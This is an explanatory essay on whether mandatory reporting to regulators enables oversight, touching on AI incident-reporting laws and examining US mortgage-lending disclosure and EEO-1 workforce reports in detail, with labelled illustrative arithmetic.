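# Does mandatory reporting of AI outcomes to regulators enable oversight?

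## What a reporting duty is and how to tell whether it works

Mandatory reporting is a legal duty to send specified information to a public authority. Drug makers, airlines, carmakers, lenders and employers have had such duties for decades, and laws in California and the European Union now impose one on some AI developers (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, 2026). New York has passed a similar law, which applies from 2027 (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, 2026). The duty normally falls on businesses. Members of the public can often report to the same office but, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), usually do not have to.

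Mandatory reporting in the United States grew out of a drug disaster. More than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which its maker had distributed without any safety testing, and in 1938 Congress required manufacturers to produce evidence of safety before they marketed a drug. In 1962 it added a duty to report adverse reactions. Gailmard, Spence and colleagues recount this history in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* and conclude from it that a company that develops and tests a product usually knows more about its dangers than the regulator does, and that a reporting duty gives the regulator some of that knowledge.

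A reporting duty is a mild form of regulation. It requires a firm to hand over facts, but does not set how safe its product must be or whom it must lend to. Whether anything improves depends on what people then do with those facts, so a law can produce thousands of reports and achieve nothing else.

### Three kinds of report

A firm files an incident report because a particular event has happened. For example, the EU's data-protection law gives an organisation 72 hours to report a breach of personal data. Every duty to report incidents needs a trigger, the legal test that decides whether an event must be reported. Some triggers cover only actual harm, while others also cover near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but did not. For example, American pilots and air traffic controllers must report near mid-air collisions.

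A firm files a periodic outcome report on a schedule, whether or not anything went wrong, and the report lists or counts results, such as loans granted and refused. Because it includes ordinary cases as well as bad ones, a reader can calculate rates and compare firms. The firm also cannot skip the filing by deciding that nothing worth reporting happened. But someone has to choose the report's fields in advance, so it has no field for a harm that nobody foresaw.

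A usage report covers how much an AI system is used, by whom and for what. *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) includes usage statistics and the fields in which a model is deployed among the things developers could tell governments. A usage report need not mention any harms, and it mainly supplies the amount of use, which is the denominator needed to turn a count of events into a rate.

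Gailmard and colleagues see an advantage in reports triggered by an event because they leave a firm less discretion than periodic filings in which it assesses its own risks, such as the quarterly reports of listed companies. That seems right when the alternative is self-assessed risk, but it is less convincing when the alternative is a plain count of outcomes, since the firm still has to decide whether an event meets the trigger, which leaves it a lot of discretion.

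All three kinds differ from public disclosure, which is information published for anyone to read. Calorie counts on American menus are an example, and no official has to read them. A regulator may publish a report it receives or keep it in its files permanently. The US Food and Drug Administration publishes its database of adverse drug events, whereas the aviation authorities release only summaries of the near-collision reports.

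### The chain from event to remedy

Reporting leads to oversight only if each of several steps succeeds. The firm has to notice a harmful event, and someone there has to judge it reportable and file a report. Someone at the regulator then has to read the report closely enough to see that it matters, open an investigation and obtain a remedy, such as a recall, a fine or a repaired system.

Suppose an industry causes 200 harmful events in a year. All the numbers in this table are invented.

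| Step | Share that gets through | Events left | Investigations if this step alone were perfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm notices the event | 60% | 120 | 10 |
| Firm judges it reportable | 50% | 60 | 12 |
| Firm files | 80% | 48 | 7.5 |
| Regulator reads closely | 25% | 12 | 24 |
| Regulator investigates | 50% | 6 | 12 |

None of these shares would cause a scandal, yet only six of the 200 events, or 3%, are investigated, and some of those six investigations will end without a remedy. Because the shares multiply, doubling any one of them doubles the number of investigations. If the regulator closely read half the reports instead of a quarter, it would read 24 closely and investigate 12. But a share that is already above 50% can't double. Penalties for missing reports target filing, and raising that share from 80% to 100% would add one or two investigations.

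The multiplication also ignores that a change at one step often affects the others. If the regulator's staff have time to read only 12 reports closely and firms start to judge every noticed event reportable, filings double from 48 to 96, but the staff still read 12 and investigations stay at six. Gailmard and colleagues argue from experience in other hazardous industries that broad criteria swamp agencies with low-priority reports, and they would begin with a narrow class of severe events. The arithmetic also treats all events as equally bad. If triage, the sorting of incoming reports by urgency and importance, picks out the worst 12 of 48 reports, the regulator loses less than the percentages suggest.

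Real figures for a whole chain are scarce, because events that drop out early tend to leave no record. American hospitals are a partial exception. The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), the department's watchdog, identified harm to patients on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, and then asked the hospitals what they had done about it. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* reports the results, and Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* gives the figures for each step. Of 266 harm events, 94 (35%) were in the hospitals' own recording systems, 49% were missing, and it was unclear what had happened to the other 16%. The most common explanation for a missing event, given for 46% of them, was that staff had not considered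 it to be harm. Hospitals were no more likely to record severe harm than temporary harm.

A companion memorandum, HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States*, examines whether hospitals reported the 94 recorded events to outside authorities. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of them, and hospitals reported five.

Fifteen events is a small sample, so this estimate is rough. If the unrecorded events were reportable as often as the recorded ones, the authorities should have received about 36 reports and got one in seven of them. About two-thirds of the missing reports would then be for events the hospital never recorded, which an inspector could not have found by checking the hospital's records against its filings.

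AI developers may do no better at noticing problems. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis of generative AI cloud services in which people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3% of the incidents. Those were faults in a running service, which someone tends to complain about. When a harm is spread thinly over many people, the developer may have no way of seeing it unless those people come forward.

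### Detection, deterrence and effects without enforcement

The chain describes detection, in which a report leads an authority to a problem that has already occurred. A reporting duty can also prevent harm through deterrence, because a firm that expects to have to report a harm, and to face trouble for it, takes more care. Kolt and colleagues suggest that a duty to report the results of safety evaluations could deter AI developers from speeding up at the expense of safety. They offer this as a prediction, without a measured case to support it.

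Deterrence depends on the chance of being caught. In the invented example, a harmful event has a 3% chance of being investigated. If a firm saves $1 million for each harmful event it does not prevent, the fine would have to exceed about $33 million for prevention to be cheaper, even if every investigation ended in a fine. But a larger fine also gives the firm a stronger reason to decide that an event was not reportable. Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed reporting systems in nine American industries for *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* and found that few are meant both to teach safety lessons and to hold companies to account, since the two aims tend to need opposite designs.

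A reporting duty can also do some good without enforcement. For example, a firm that must count something has to build a way to count it, which gives its managers a figure they did not have before. *Targeting Transparency* (Weil, Graham and Fung, 2013) reports that when chemical companies had to disclose toxic pollution, some cut it before the press and public had responded. Water suppliers made similar early changes. But in both cases the figures were going to be public, so the managers may have been reacting to the publicity they expected rather than to the figures themselves.

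The hospital audits are a less direct test because those records were internal. HHS OIG had enough information to tell what happened after 48 of the recorded harms. The hospitals had investigated 17 and made some improvement after 11, so most of the 48 led to neither.

Reporting can also work through outsiders, but only if the reports are published. Environmental groups rank polluters and consumer groups rank airlines, which turns raw filings into information customers can use. Weil and colleagues describe a cycle in which people must see the information, understand it and choose differently, and the company must then notice and respond as the law intended. Any of these steps can easily fail. For example, hospitals that must publish some measures of patient safety may neglect the unpublished ones, or discourage high-risk patients who would worsen their figures. Confidential filing avoids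 these distortions and probably makes reports franker, but only the regulator can read them.

### Why success is hard to measure

Counting reports is the obvious way to judge a reporting duty and, on its own, a nearly useless one. Mengesha and colleagues point out that a raw count mixes three quantities. Put as a formula:

reports = amount of use × harm per unit of use × share of harms reported

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reports about a product rise from 100 to 300 in a year. That rise could occur because three times as many people are using the product, because it has become three times as dangerous, or because its makers have gone from reporting 20% of harms to reporting 60%, in which case the duty is working well.

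A count drawn from news-based incident records can differ widely from the number of events. Mengesha and colleagues searched such records for conversations in which a chatbot had encouraged suicide or self-harm, or failed to discourage it. They counted two for 2024 and estimated between 10,014 and 110,025 for 2025. The 2025 estimate rests on only 12 entries, and nearly all of it must come from three composite ones, including a statement by OpenAI about its own users. Much of the increase therefore reflects OpenAI publishing a figure.

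England's national database of hospital safety incidents offers a longer record. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) found 66,931 reports from acute hospitals for 2003 to 2005 and 1,093,091 for 2013, an increase too large to be explained by hospitals becoming more dangerous. Comparing hospitals in a single year, they found almost no relation between a hospital's reporting rate and its death rate, adjusted for the mix of patients (a correlation of −0.01). They advised against using reporting rates to judge safety, which the regulator was then doing. Their summary adds that hospitals with more reports faced fewer legal claims, but their regression shows no significant link between claims and the overall reporting rate, so that finding deserves little weight. The death rate is a blunt measure of safety, but if more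 dangerous hospitals reported more often, the comparison should have shown some sign of it.

Counting cases is better than counting reports, but it can overstate what the duty contributed. In the invented example, a lawsuit, a newspaper or a whistleblower might have prompted some of the six investigations anyway. If that is true of four, the duty added two cases, plus perhaps a few months' head start on the others. Nobody can observe what would have happened without the duty, so the next best evidence is a case file that records what prompted the case, with dates. Such a file deserves more weight than an agency's general assurance that its data "informed" enforcement, since an agency that runs a database has an interest in crediting it.

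Deterrence also makes it harder to tell whether a reporting duty works, because a duty that prevented every harm would produce no incident reports or cases, just as one that everyone ignored would.

### Four questions for any reporting regime

Public health officials faced these difficulties long ago with disease surveillance. In *Updated Guidelines for Evaluating Public Health Surveillance Systems*, German, Lee and colleagues ask evaluators to look at a system's data quality and its sensitivity, meaning its ability to detect the events it exists to detect. They define surveillance by its use in public health action. American administrative law has a blunter standard. Under the Paperwork Reduction Act, which governs federal agencies' demands for information, a collection should have "practical utility". The U.S. Code (2018) defines this as the agency's ability to use what it collects, and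 above all to process it "in a timely and useful fashion". The U.S. Senate report on the Act's 1995 revision treats need and practical utility as its fundamental standards. However, an agency can meet the practical utility standard without using the information, and the standard does not cover the firms.

Judging whether a reporting duty works involves four questions about the steps from a filing to a result. Each needs a separate answer, because firms may behave better even if no official reads their reports, and flawless data may change nothing.

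1. Are the reports complete and true? Answering this takes a second source of events that does not depend on the firms that report, as HHS OIG had when it started from harm it had identified itself.
2. Does anyone use them? The evidence is mundane: staff assigned to read, a working screen (a statistical or rule-based test that picks out which reports or firms to examine), outside research that draws on the data.
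3. Did they start cases that would not otherwise have begun? Here the origin and date of each case matter more than the total.
4. Did conduct change? The best evidence compares firms under the duty with similar firms outside it, before and after it began, and measures conduct by something other than the firms' own reports, which can improve while nothing else does.

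## Mortgage-lending data and the cases it started

The US Home Mortgage Disclosure Act, passed in 1975, is one of the few reporting laws that have run long enough, and publicly enough, to answer these questions. Under it, most American mortgage lenders file outcome reports on their home lending every year, and anyone can read most of the data. One purpose of the reports is to help people catch lenders that violate the Fair Housing Act of 1968 or the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which prohibit lenders from discriminating by race, sex and several other characteristics.

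### What lenders have had to report

The Act came out of a dispute over redlining, the practice of refusing mortgages in particular neighbourhoods even to creditworthy borrowers. Community groups accused banks of abandoning the inner cities, but few people had figures that could settle the dispute. According to the Transparency Policy Project's *Disclosing Lending Practices to Reduce Discrimination*, the banking industry opposed disclosure and the bill passed the Senate by 47 votes to 45. The first version required lenders to report little more than the locations of their home loans.

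McKinney and Pap (1978), in *An Analysis of the Effectiveness of the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act*, examined how people used these early figures in and around Cleveland. They interviewed 15 housing organisations and 29 of the county's 38 reporting lenders, and concluded that both groups found the data useful. But the data covered only loans, not applications, so if a bank had made few loans in a district, readers couldn't tell whether it had turned people away or few had applied. McKinney and Pap recommended that Congress add information on demand for loans.

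Congress did so in 1989. The year before, the *Atlanta Journal-Constitution* had published "The Color of Money", a series on redlining in Atlanta. The national attention it received helped the case for better data. The table below lists the later additions.

| Change | What lenders began to report | What a reader could now look for |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 law | Location of home loans | Neighbourhoods with few loans |
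| 1989 amendment | Applications as well as loans, the lender's decision, and the applicant's race, sex and income | Differences in refusal rates |
| Pricing rule, in force from 2004 | Price of loans well above market rates | Differences in price among expensive loans |
| Expanded fields, from 2018 | Credit score, debt relative to income, loan relative to property value, and the recommendation of any automated underwriting system | Whether credit risk accounts for a difference |

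An automated underwriting system is software that assesses an application and recommends, for example, approving it or passing it to a human underwriter.

### How a filing becomes a case

*Fair Lending* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, describes how regulators screened the pricing data. Lenders filed each calendar year's data by the following 1 March. The Federal Reserve, the US central bank, corrected obvious errors, then matched each lender's loans to minority borrowers with its loans to white borrowers of similar income, for similar amounts, in the same places and at about the same time. If the difference in price, or in the share of high-priced loans, was statistically significant, the Federal Reserve put the lender on a list for the other agencies. The list based on the 2006 data included 260 of 8,886 lenders.

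A bank on the list could generally expect an examination within 12 to 18 months. The examiners asked for information missing from the filing, such as credit scores and the lender's pricing policies, and ran the comparison again. They also asked how much freedom loan officers had to set prices, because discretion makes discrimination easier. If the gap remained, they interviewed staff and read individual loan files, looking for similar applicants whom the lender had treated differently. *Do Home Mortgage Disclosure Act Data Prove Lending Discrimination?* gives much the same account. Stackhouse wrote it in 2018, when she ran bank supervision at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, and added that examiners rarely find discrimination and more often find weak training or controls.

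The next step is a referral to the Justice Department, which a banking regulator must make when it has "reason to believe" that a lender has a pattern or practice of discrimination. This standard requires less than proof. *Appeal Fair Lending Referral Q4 2024*, from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, reports that the OCC's ombudsman upheld one such referral on appeal because examiners do not need overwhelming proof before they refer. The Justice Department then investigates again, usually with more years of data and against the lender's lawyers and statisticians. If it sues, the usual result is a consent order, a settlement that a court approves and can enforce.

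The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), a bank regulator, referred First Lowndes Bank in Alabama to the Justice Department based on 2004 pricing data, the first available. The Justice Department alleged that the bank had charged Black customers more than similar white customers for loans on manufactured homes. In 2008 the bank denied this but agreed to pay the borrowers up to $185,000, plus interest.

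Four years is slow, and the deadline for suing nearly made such cases impossible. Lenders reported a January 2006 loan in March 2007, and the agencies generally had the list by September 2007. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act gave the Justice Department two years from the violation to sue, which left four months to examine the bank, make a referral and investigate. The Fair Housing Act allowed longer, and lenders often, but not always, agreed to extend the deadline. Congress lengthened the two-year limit to five years in 2010.

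The first major case came before this routine existed. GAO's *Fair Lending* (1996) reports that the Justice Department opened its first investigation of lending discrimination under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act in 1989 and sued Decatur Federal Savings and Loan of Atlanta in 1992. The department had filed nine more such suits by August 1996. GAO attributes the investigation to Congress's changes to the law and to attention from the media and community groups. The Atlanta newspaper series probably helped prompt the case against the Atlanta lender, but GAO doesn't name any newspaper, so its report doesn't document that link. This first major federal suit came 17 years after the first disclosure law, and reporters and campaigners had been using the data for much of that time.

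### Why a gap in refusals is not proof

In a hypothetical example, a lender sorts applicants into low and high credit tiers and refuses 35% of the low tier and 8% of the high tier, regardless of race.

| Credit tier | Black applicants | Refused | White applicants | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 300 | 105 (35%) | 400 | 140 (35%) |
| High | 100 | 8 (8%) | 1,200 | 96 (8%) |
| Both | 400 | 113 (28%) | 1,600 | 236 (15%) |

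This lender treats Black and white applicants alike within each credit tier, but someone who had just the bottom row would see only that it refuses Black applicants nearly twice as often as white ones. The gap is more than six times its standard error, so chance is not a plausible explanation, and a screen of refusal rates would put the lender on the list. The gap arises because three-quarters of the Black applicants are in the low tier, compared with a quarter of the white ones. Credit tier is a confounder because it affects the decision and differs between the groups.

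A missing confounder can also hide discrimination. Suppose a second invented lender has 400 Black applicants, 300 in the high tier and 100 in the low tier, and 1,600 white applicants split evenly between the two. It refuses white applicants at the same rates as before, 35% in the low tier and 8% in the high tier, but refuses Black applicants at 45% and 15%. Overall it refuses 22.5% of Black applicants and 21.5% of white applicants, a gap too small for a screen to pick out, even though Black applicants do worse in both tiers. Most discussion of the mortgage data concerns false alarms like the first lender. Missed discrimination is harder to complain about because nobody knows it has happened.

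Adding the credit tier still leaves the problem of small samples. The first lender's high tier has only 100 Black applicants, of whom it refused eight. If it had refused 12, the difference from the refusal rate for white applicants would still not be statistically significant. Small lenders can therefore discriminate for a long time without producing a significant result, and pooling several years of filings only partly solves this.

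Tables alone also cannot settle whether a lender discriminated illegally. American regulators have long recognised two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating people differently because of race. Disparate impact means applying the same rule to everyone when the rule falls harder on one group and the lender either has no business need for it or could have met that need with a less harmful rule. The first lender's equal treatment within tiers answers a charge of disparate treatment, but a charge of disparate impact depends on how it drew the tiers. If the low tier reflects a real difference in the risk of default, the lender has a defence. If it rests on something like a minimum loan size, an example GAO uses, an investigator should start with the overall gap.

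The best-known attempt to deal with confounding is a 1992 study by the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston. Filings for its region showed that lenders refused minority applicants more often, but the filings lacked credit histories and most of the other facts that lenders weigh. The bank's economists collected those facts from Boston-area lenders and concluded that race still helped predict refusals after accounting for them. Accounting for them did shrink the gap in refusal rates, so the public figures had overstated the effect of race. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the study had unusual force because it came from a bank regulator rather than a campaign group. Like every analysis of this kind, it could not rule out that other relevant facts were missing.

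The fields added to the routine filing in 2018 cover much of what the Boston economists had to collect by hand. The software's recommendation is especially useful because it lets an examiner separate the software's assessment from the staff's decision. If applicants with the same recommendation fare differently by race, the examiner should examine the staff's decisions. If the recommendations themselves differ by race, the cause is either the applicants' finances or the way the software weighs them. Following the software's recommendations doesn't clear a lender of discrimination, because the software's rules can also have a disparate impact.

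The public version of the data leaves out the credit scores and the recommendations to protect borrowers' privacy, so regulators can run the better test but reporters and community groups mostly cannot. In 2009, GAO listed confidential reporting as a cheaper way to add credit data and noted that outsiders would gain little from it.

### How many cases came out

From 2005 to 2008 the banking regulators made 118 referrals to the Justice Department. About half concerned marital status, typically lenders requiring a spouse to co-sign a loan, and the Justice Department generally sent these back for the regulator to resolve. Mortgage screens led to fewer referrals. GAO reviewed 110 examinations of lenders that three regulators had flagged through their screens, and found that 11 had led to a referral over mortgage prices.

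One in ten may be a respectable rate for a screen that had no credit scores, but it is hard to judge without knowing how often the same examiners would have found a violation at a lender chosen at random. A Federal Reserve official told GAO that many referrals of state-chartered banks came from routine examinations rather than the list, which suggests the screen was not the main source of cases even where agencies used it properly.

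The number of referrals also depended heavily on the agency. The OCC identified 113 lenders for attention in the 2006 data, more than any other regulator, but made one referral in four years. The FDIC identified 47 and made 91 referrals over the same period, including those from routine examinations. It seems unlikely that better conduct by the national banks the OCC supervises explains this difference. The FDIC and the Federal Reserve were willing to refer a lender mainly on statistical analysis, whereas the OCC wanted a review of loan files first.

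Follow-up was weakest for the lenders that the screen flagged most often. Independent mortgage companies, which do not take deposits and so had no bank regulator, were about a fifth of filers but nearly half of the 2006 list. On average, 116 of them appeared on the list each year. Bank regulators conducted more than 400 examinations based on the 2005 and 2006 data. The Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) and the Federal Trade Commission, which shared responsibility for the independents with the Justice Department, together opened 22 investigations from 2005 to mid-2009, 13 of them in 2009. HUD's unit for this work had eight staff. Many of the independents specialised in subprime loans, expensive mortgages for people with poor credit, and defaults on these loans were by then driving a wave of foreclosures.

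Congress responded in 2010 by creating the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which can examine non-bank mortgage lenders as well as large banks. The counts of referrals since then are patchy, but they moved a good deal:

| Year | Referrals to the Justice Department by all banking regulators |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 37 |
| 2006 | 34 |
| 2007 | 27 |
| 2008 | 20 |
| 2020 | 12 |
| 2022 | 22 |
| 2023 | 33 |

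The first four figures come from GAO, and those for 2020 and 2023 from the CFPB's *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2024). The 2022 figure, 33, comes from the National Law Review, which called it a record, though GAO's figures show it was not. The CFPB made 18 of the 33, and they included credit cards and other loans that the mortgage filings do not cover.

Between 2021 and 2024 the Justice Department also ran a campaign against redlining with the CFPB and the OCC. It led to 15 settlements worth $150 million in relief, according to department figures reported by Banking Dive. The filings are best suited to detecting redlining, because an investigator can compare the share of a lender's applications that come from mostly Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods with the share at similar lenders nearby. Credit scores matter less here because the concern is people who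 never applied.

### False and missing entries

Screening lenders depends on accurate filings, but regulators were slow to punish inaccurate ones. GAO's 1996 report found that agencies typically just told lenders to correct and resubmit their data, despite long-standing doubts about its accuracy. HUD and the FDIC imposed the first fines in fiscal year 1994, nearly two decades after the Act.

The worst failures since then have been at large lenders. In 2023 the CFPB found that, from 2016 until late 2020, hundreds of Bank of America loan officers had recorded that applicants declined to give their race, ethnicity and sex when the officers had not asked. The bank paid a $12 million penalty. In 2019 the CFPB found that Freedom Mortgage had intentionally misreported some fields from at least 2014 to 2017. It later sued the company, which was the third-largest American mortgage lender by number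 of loans in 2020, alleging errors throughout its filing for that year.

Entries like Bank of America's do more damage than random mistakes because an applicant with no recorded race drops out of any comparison by race. A loan officer who skips the question therefore also removes the evidence of how the bank treated that person. The public file can show that a lender has an unusually high share of refusals to answer, but not whether the applicants really refused, which is why the CFPB's order made Bank of America record and audit its telephone applications. The share of applications without demographic information has been rising across the industry since 2019.

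### What has happened since 2025

The mortgage filings have continued largely unchanged since the change of administration in Washington. The CFPB's *Activity Log* lists the release of the 2025 mortgage data, and a CFPB notice raised the asset threshold below which banks are exempt only in line with inflation, from $58 million to $59 million. The collection of small-business lending data, which Congress ordered in 2010, has been cut back. Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Narrows Small Business Lending Data Collection Requirements* describes a reduced version that lenders need not comply with until January 2028.

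Officials have changed what they will do with the data. In April 2025 the CFPB said that it would move away from cases based "solely on statistical evidence", as Banking Dive reported. The *Fair Lending Report of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau 2024*, published in December 2025, stated that the agency had followed an executive order and stopped using disparate impact. It had also closed the parts of open examinations and investigations that relied on disparate impact, and terminated orders based on it. The agency now concentrates on direct evidence of intentional racial discrimination with identified victims. HUD proposed in January 2026 to repeal its own disparate-impact rules, according to the Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor. In April 2026 the CFPB issued a final rule on fair-lending enforcement, which Kaplinsky (2026), in *CFPB Rule Recalibrates Fair Lending Compliance*,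 called significant. Inside Mortgage Finance reported that consumer groups had sued over the rule.

If an agency will act only on direct evidence of intent, that limits its use of mortgage data more than a smaller budget would. The agency can still screen the loans for statistical patterns, but it can't bring a case on the results alone, because a list of loans doesn't show what a loan officer intended.

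The Justice Department also tried to end settlements it had already won. In May 2025 it asked a court to terminate its five-year redlining order against Trustmark Bank, which dated from October 2021, and the court agreed the next day (Gil, 2026, *United States of America v. Trustmark National Bank*). According to Consumer Finance Monitor's *Court Denies Early Termination of Lakeland Bank Redlining Consent Order* (2026), courts went on to end the orders against Evolve, Ameris and Patriot banks. Then fair-housing groups began to object, and judges refused to end the orders against Essa and Lakeland banks or to undo a settlement with Townstone Financial, a Chicago mortgage company. In the Lakeland case, the judge noted that the bank had paid out only about 65% of a $12 million fund for borrowers in Black and Hispanic neighbourhoods.

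Some enforcement has continued. In February 2026 the government settled with Colony Ridge, a Texas land developer accused of targeting Hispanic buyers with loans they could not afford. The NewsLINK Group reports a $68 million settlement with a Texas lender and developer that month. The complaint against Colony Ridge relied on its advertising and on foreclosure and property records, not on a gap in mortgage filings. Cooley's *Key Fair Lending Updates From the Fed's 2025 Interagency Webinar* reports that Federal Reserve examiners were still looking for redlining and price disparities in December 2025.

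Some of the decline also began earlier. Orrick's *CFPB's 2024 fair lending report outlines new focus in fair lending oversight* reports that CFPB referrals fell from 18 to four in 2024, the last full year of the previous administration. A single year's count can change for many reasons, including which investigations happen to finish.

Still, the sequence is close to a natural experiment. The officials in charge changed while the reporting duty hardly did, and the redlining campaign ended. A reporting law does not force an agency to bring cases. Others can still act on the public data. GAO noted in 2009 that the Supreme Court had just upheld states' right to enforce their own fair-lending laws against national banks, and private groups can sue. But private groups have to start from the version of the data without credit scores, and their successes since 2025 have been in defending orders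 the government had already obtained, which is much easier than building a new case.

### The mortgage data and the four questions

The filings are reasonably complete for applications because bank examiners check them against loan files, but the demographic fields are getting worse. The larger gap is that the filings leave out what happens before an application. GAO found no reliable data on whether loan officers discourage people from applying or steer them towards expensive loans. Some agencies had sent testers to pose as borrowers, but most had stopped because the tests were costly and the results were hard to interpret.

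Officials and outsiders have used the filings more thoroughly than most regulatory data. Federal regulators also consulted lending records when banks applied to merge, so the data could affect banks even when nobody was suing. In 1989 the Federal Reserve refused a merger involving Continental Illinois, a Chicago bank, because it had not met its duty to serve its community, and advocacy groups learned to file objections to other mergers.

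The filings led to some cases, but fewer than their volume would suggest. GAO listed the origins of the seven fair-lending cases the Justice Department settled from 2005 to May 2009. One, First Lowndes, came directly from the mortgage data. Another came from a Federal Reserve referral over car loans, and five came from the department's own investigations, some of which may have drawn on the filings. Four of the seven concerned car loans, for which lenders file no such data. The government evidently found discrimination there through complaints and ordinary investigations, without a reporting duty, though it may have missed much more.

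Lenders probably changed their conduct in the 1990s. Banks set up products and divisions for low-income borrowers, and some researchers concluded that disclosure might have helped expand lending to minorities. But the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977, which requires banks to serve the areas where they take deposits, also encouraged these changes, and community groups were becoming better at negotiating. The Transparency Policy Project, which is sympathetic to disclosure, accepts that these effects are hard to separate.

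## Sixty years of workforce diversity reports

American employers began filing workforce reports in 1966, nine years before the mortgage law. Like mortgage reports, these are periodic, break down outcomes by race and sex, and are meant partly to help officials find discrimination. But Congress required mortgage reports by statute and made most of the data public, while a federal commission required workforce reports by regulation and had to keep each employer's filing confidential. In December 2026 the commission voted to end the workforce reporting requirement.

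### What employers filed

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employment discrimination based on race, colour, sex, national origin or religion, and it created the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) to enforce the ban. It also requires employers to keep records relevant to whether discrimination has occurred and to make whatever reports the EEOC prescribes. In 1966 the EEOC prescribed an annual form, the EEO-1. Private employers with at least 100 employees had to file it, as did federal contractors with at least 50 employees and $50,000 in contracts. The EEOC's (2026) proposal to abolish the form put the number of filers at about 110,000.

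The form is a grid with ten job categories, from senior executives to service workers, and the employer enters the number of men and women of each racial and ethnic group in each. An employer with several sites fills in a grid for each site. SHRM, an association of human resources managers, counted 180 data fields per location in 2019. At first, employers classified staff by looking at them. Since 2005 the EEOC has preferred that employees identify themselves, although an employer can still classify someone who declines.

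The grid counts people in jobs, not applicants, so it has the same gap that the mortgage data had before 1989.

The EEOC later added five similar forms for other bodies.

| Form | Who had to file | Position before the 2026 vote |
|---|---|---|
| EEO-1 | Private employers | Annual |
| EEO-2 | Joint union and employer committees that run apprenticeships | Not collected since 1981 |
| EEO-3 | Local unions | Every two years |
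| EEO-4 | State and local governments | Every two years |
| EEO-5 | Public school systems | Every two years |
| EEO-6 | Colleges and universities | Not collected since 1993, when the Education Department took over |

The EEO-2 lapsed because the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that approves federal forms, rejected a request to revise it. The rule requiring it stayed in force for 45 years though nobody filed, because no expiry or review clause forced a decision. The Biden administration also skipped the 2024 rounds of the EEO-3 and EEO-5 to save money.

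### Why outsiders could not see a company's filing

Title VII makes it a crime for EEOC staff to publish information the agency collects under its reporting and investigative powers until a legal proceeding involving that information begins. This protects employers, most of whom have not been accused of anything. The EEOC did publish totals by industry, state and job category. The National Women's Law Center's *EEOC's Latest Attack on Civil Rights* (2026) uses these totals to show that nearly twice as many men as women were senior executives in 2023.

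Totals don't identify individual employers, however. Reporters in Atlanta could use lending records to investigate particular banks, but nobody outside government could use EEO-1 reports that way unless a company released its own. Some companies did so after the murder of George Floyd in 2020. Other companies' reports could have an effect only if officials used them.

### How officials used the reports

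Most of the EEOC's work begins with a complaint, or charge. The agency receives more than 88,000 a year, according to the Associated Press (Olson and Savage, 2026, *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection*). Because the employer's report was already on file, an investigator could look at its workforce before contacting it. Jenny Yang, a former EEOC chair, told Bloomberg Government that the reports helped staff judge whether a complaint was part of a wider pattern (*EEOC Plan to Cut Race, Sex Reports Carries Downsides for Agency*, 2026). If it did not seem to be, they could ask the employer for less information.

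The EEOC can also open a case without a complaint, through a commissioner's charge. The clearest example of a report leading to one involves a California supermarket chain. Nobody had reported discrimination, but a magistrate judge wrote that the "impetus" for the charge was the company's EEO-1, which showed an almost entirely Hispanic workforce. The EEOC was investigating whether the chain failed to hire people who were not Hispanic. The case became public because the agency went to court to enforce a subpoena.

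The Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs (OFCCP), a Labor Department agency that audited federal contractors, used EEO-1 filings to help identify which companies fell under its authority. It gave priority to contractors with more workers, and SHRM's account suggests it took those headcounts from the EEO-1. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order behind most of the OFCCP's work.

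Litigants also used the reports in court, usually to support other evidence. In a suit that a Michigan trucking company settled for $5.5 million, the EEOC compared the company's filings with its job applications and alleged a statistically significant disparity against women. The agency's complaint against Bass Pro, a retailer that settled for $10.5 million in 2017, cited filings that showed few minority employees. Employers can use their reports too, since a diverse workforce may contradict a discrimination claim.

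An invented example shows why the trucking case needed the applications. Suppose a company reports 200 drivers, four of them women, while women are 6% of drivers at similar companies nearby. At that rate it would have 12 women, and the shortfall of eight is about 2.4 standard deviations, large enough for a screen to flag. The company would report the same grid whether women were 2% of its applicants, meaning it hired them at the same rate as men, or 6%, meaning it hired them at about a third of the rate for men.

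This kind of screen also flags some employers by chance. If 110,000 employers all hired fairly from the same pool, about 2,500 would still fall two standard deviations or more below average. A commission that receives 88,000 complaints a year could not investigate all of those employers and would need some other basis for choosing among them.

### How many cases began with a filing

Nobody seems to have published a count of the investigations that began with one of these reports or the lawsuits that relied on one. In its July 2026 proposal, the EEOC argued that the reports contribute little to enforcement and estimated employers' costs to the cent, but it gave no such count, and neither did the proposal's opponents. NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule* (2026) reports that the agency has recovered billions of dollars for workers since the 1960s and that the data played a role in many cases,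 but that role could be anything from providing the first clue to filling a paragraph in a complaint.

The EEOC, which holds the case files, had a reason to publish a low number, and its former officials had a reason to cite a high one. The most likely explanation for this gap is that the agency never systematically recorded what prompted each case. If so, it can't tell whether the filings started two cases a year or 200, and neither its claim that their benefits are "marginal" nor its critics' claim that they are vital is based on measurement.

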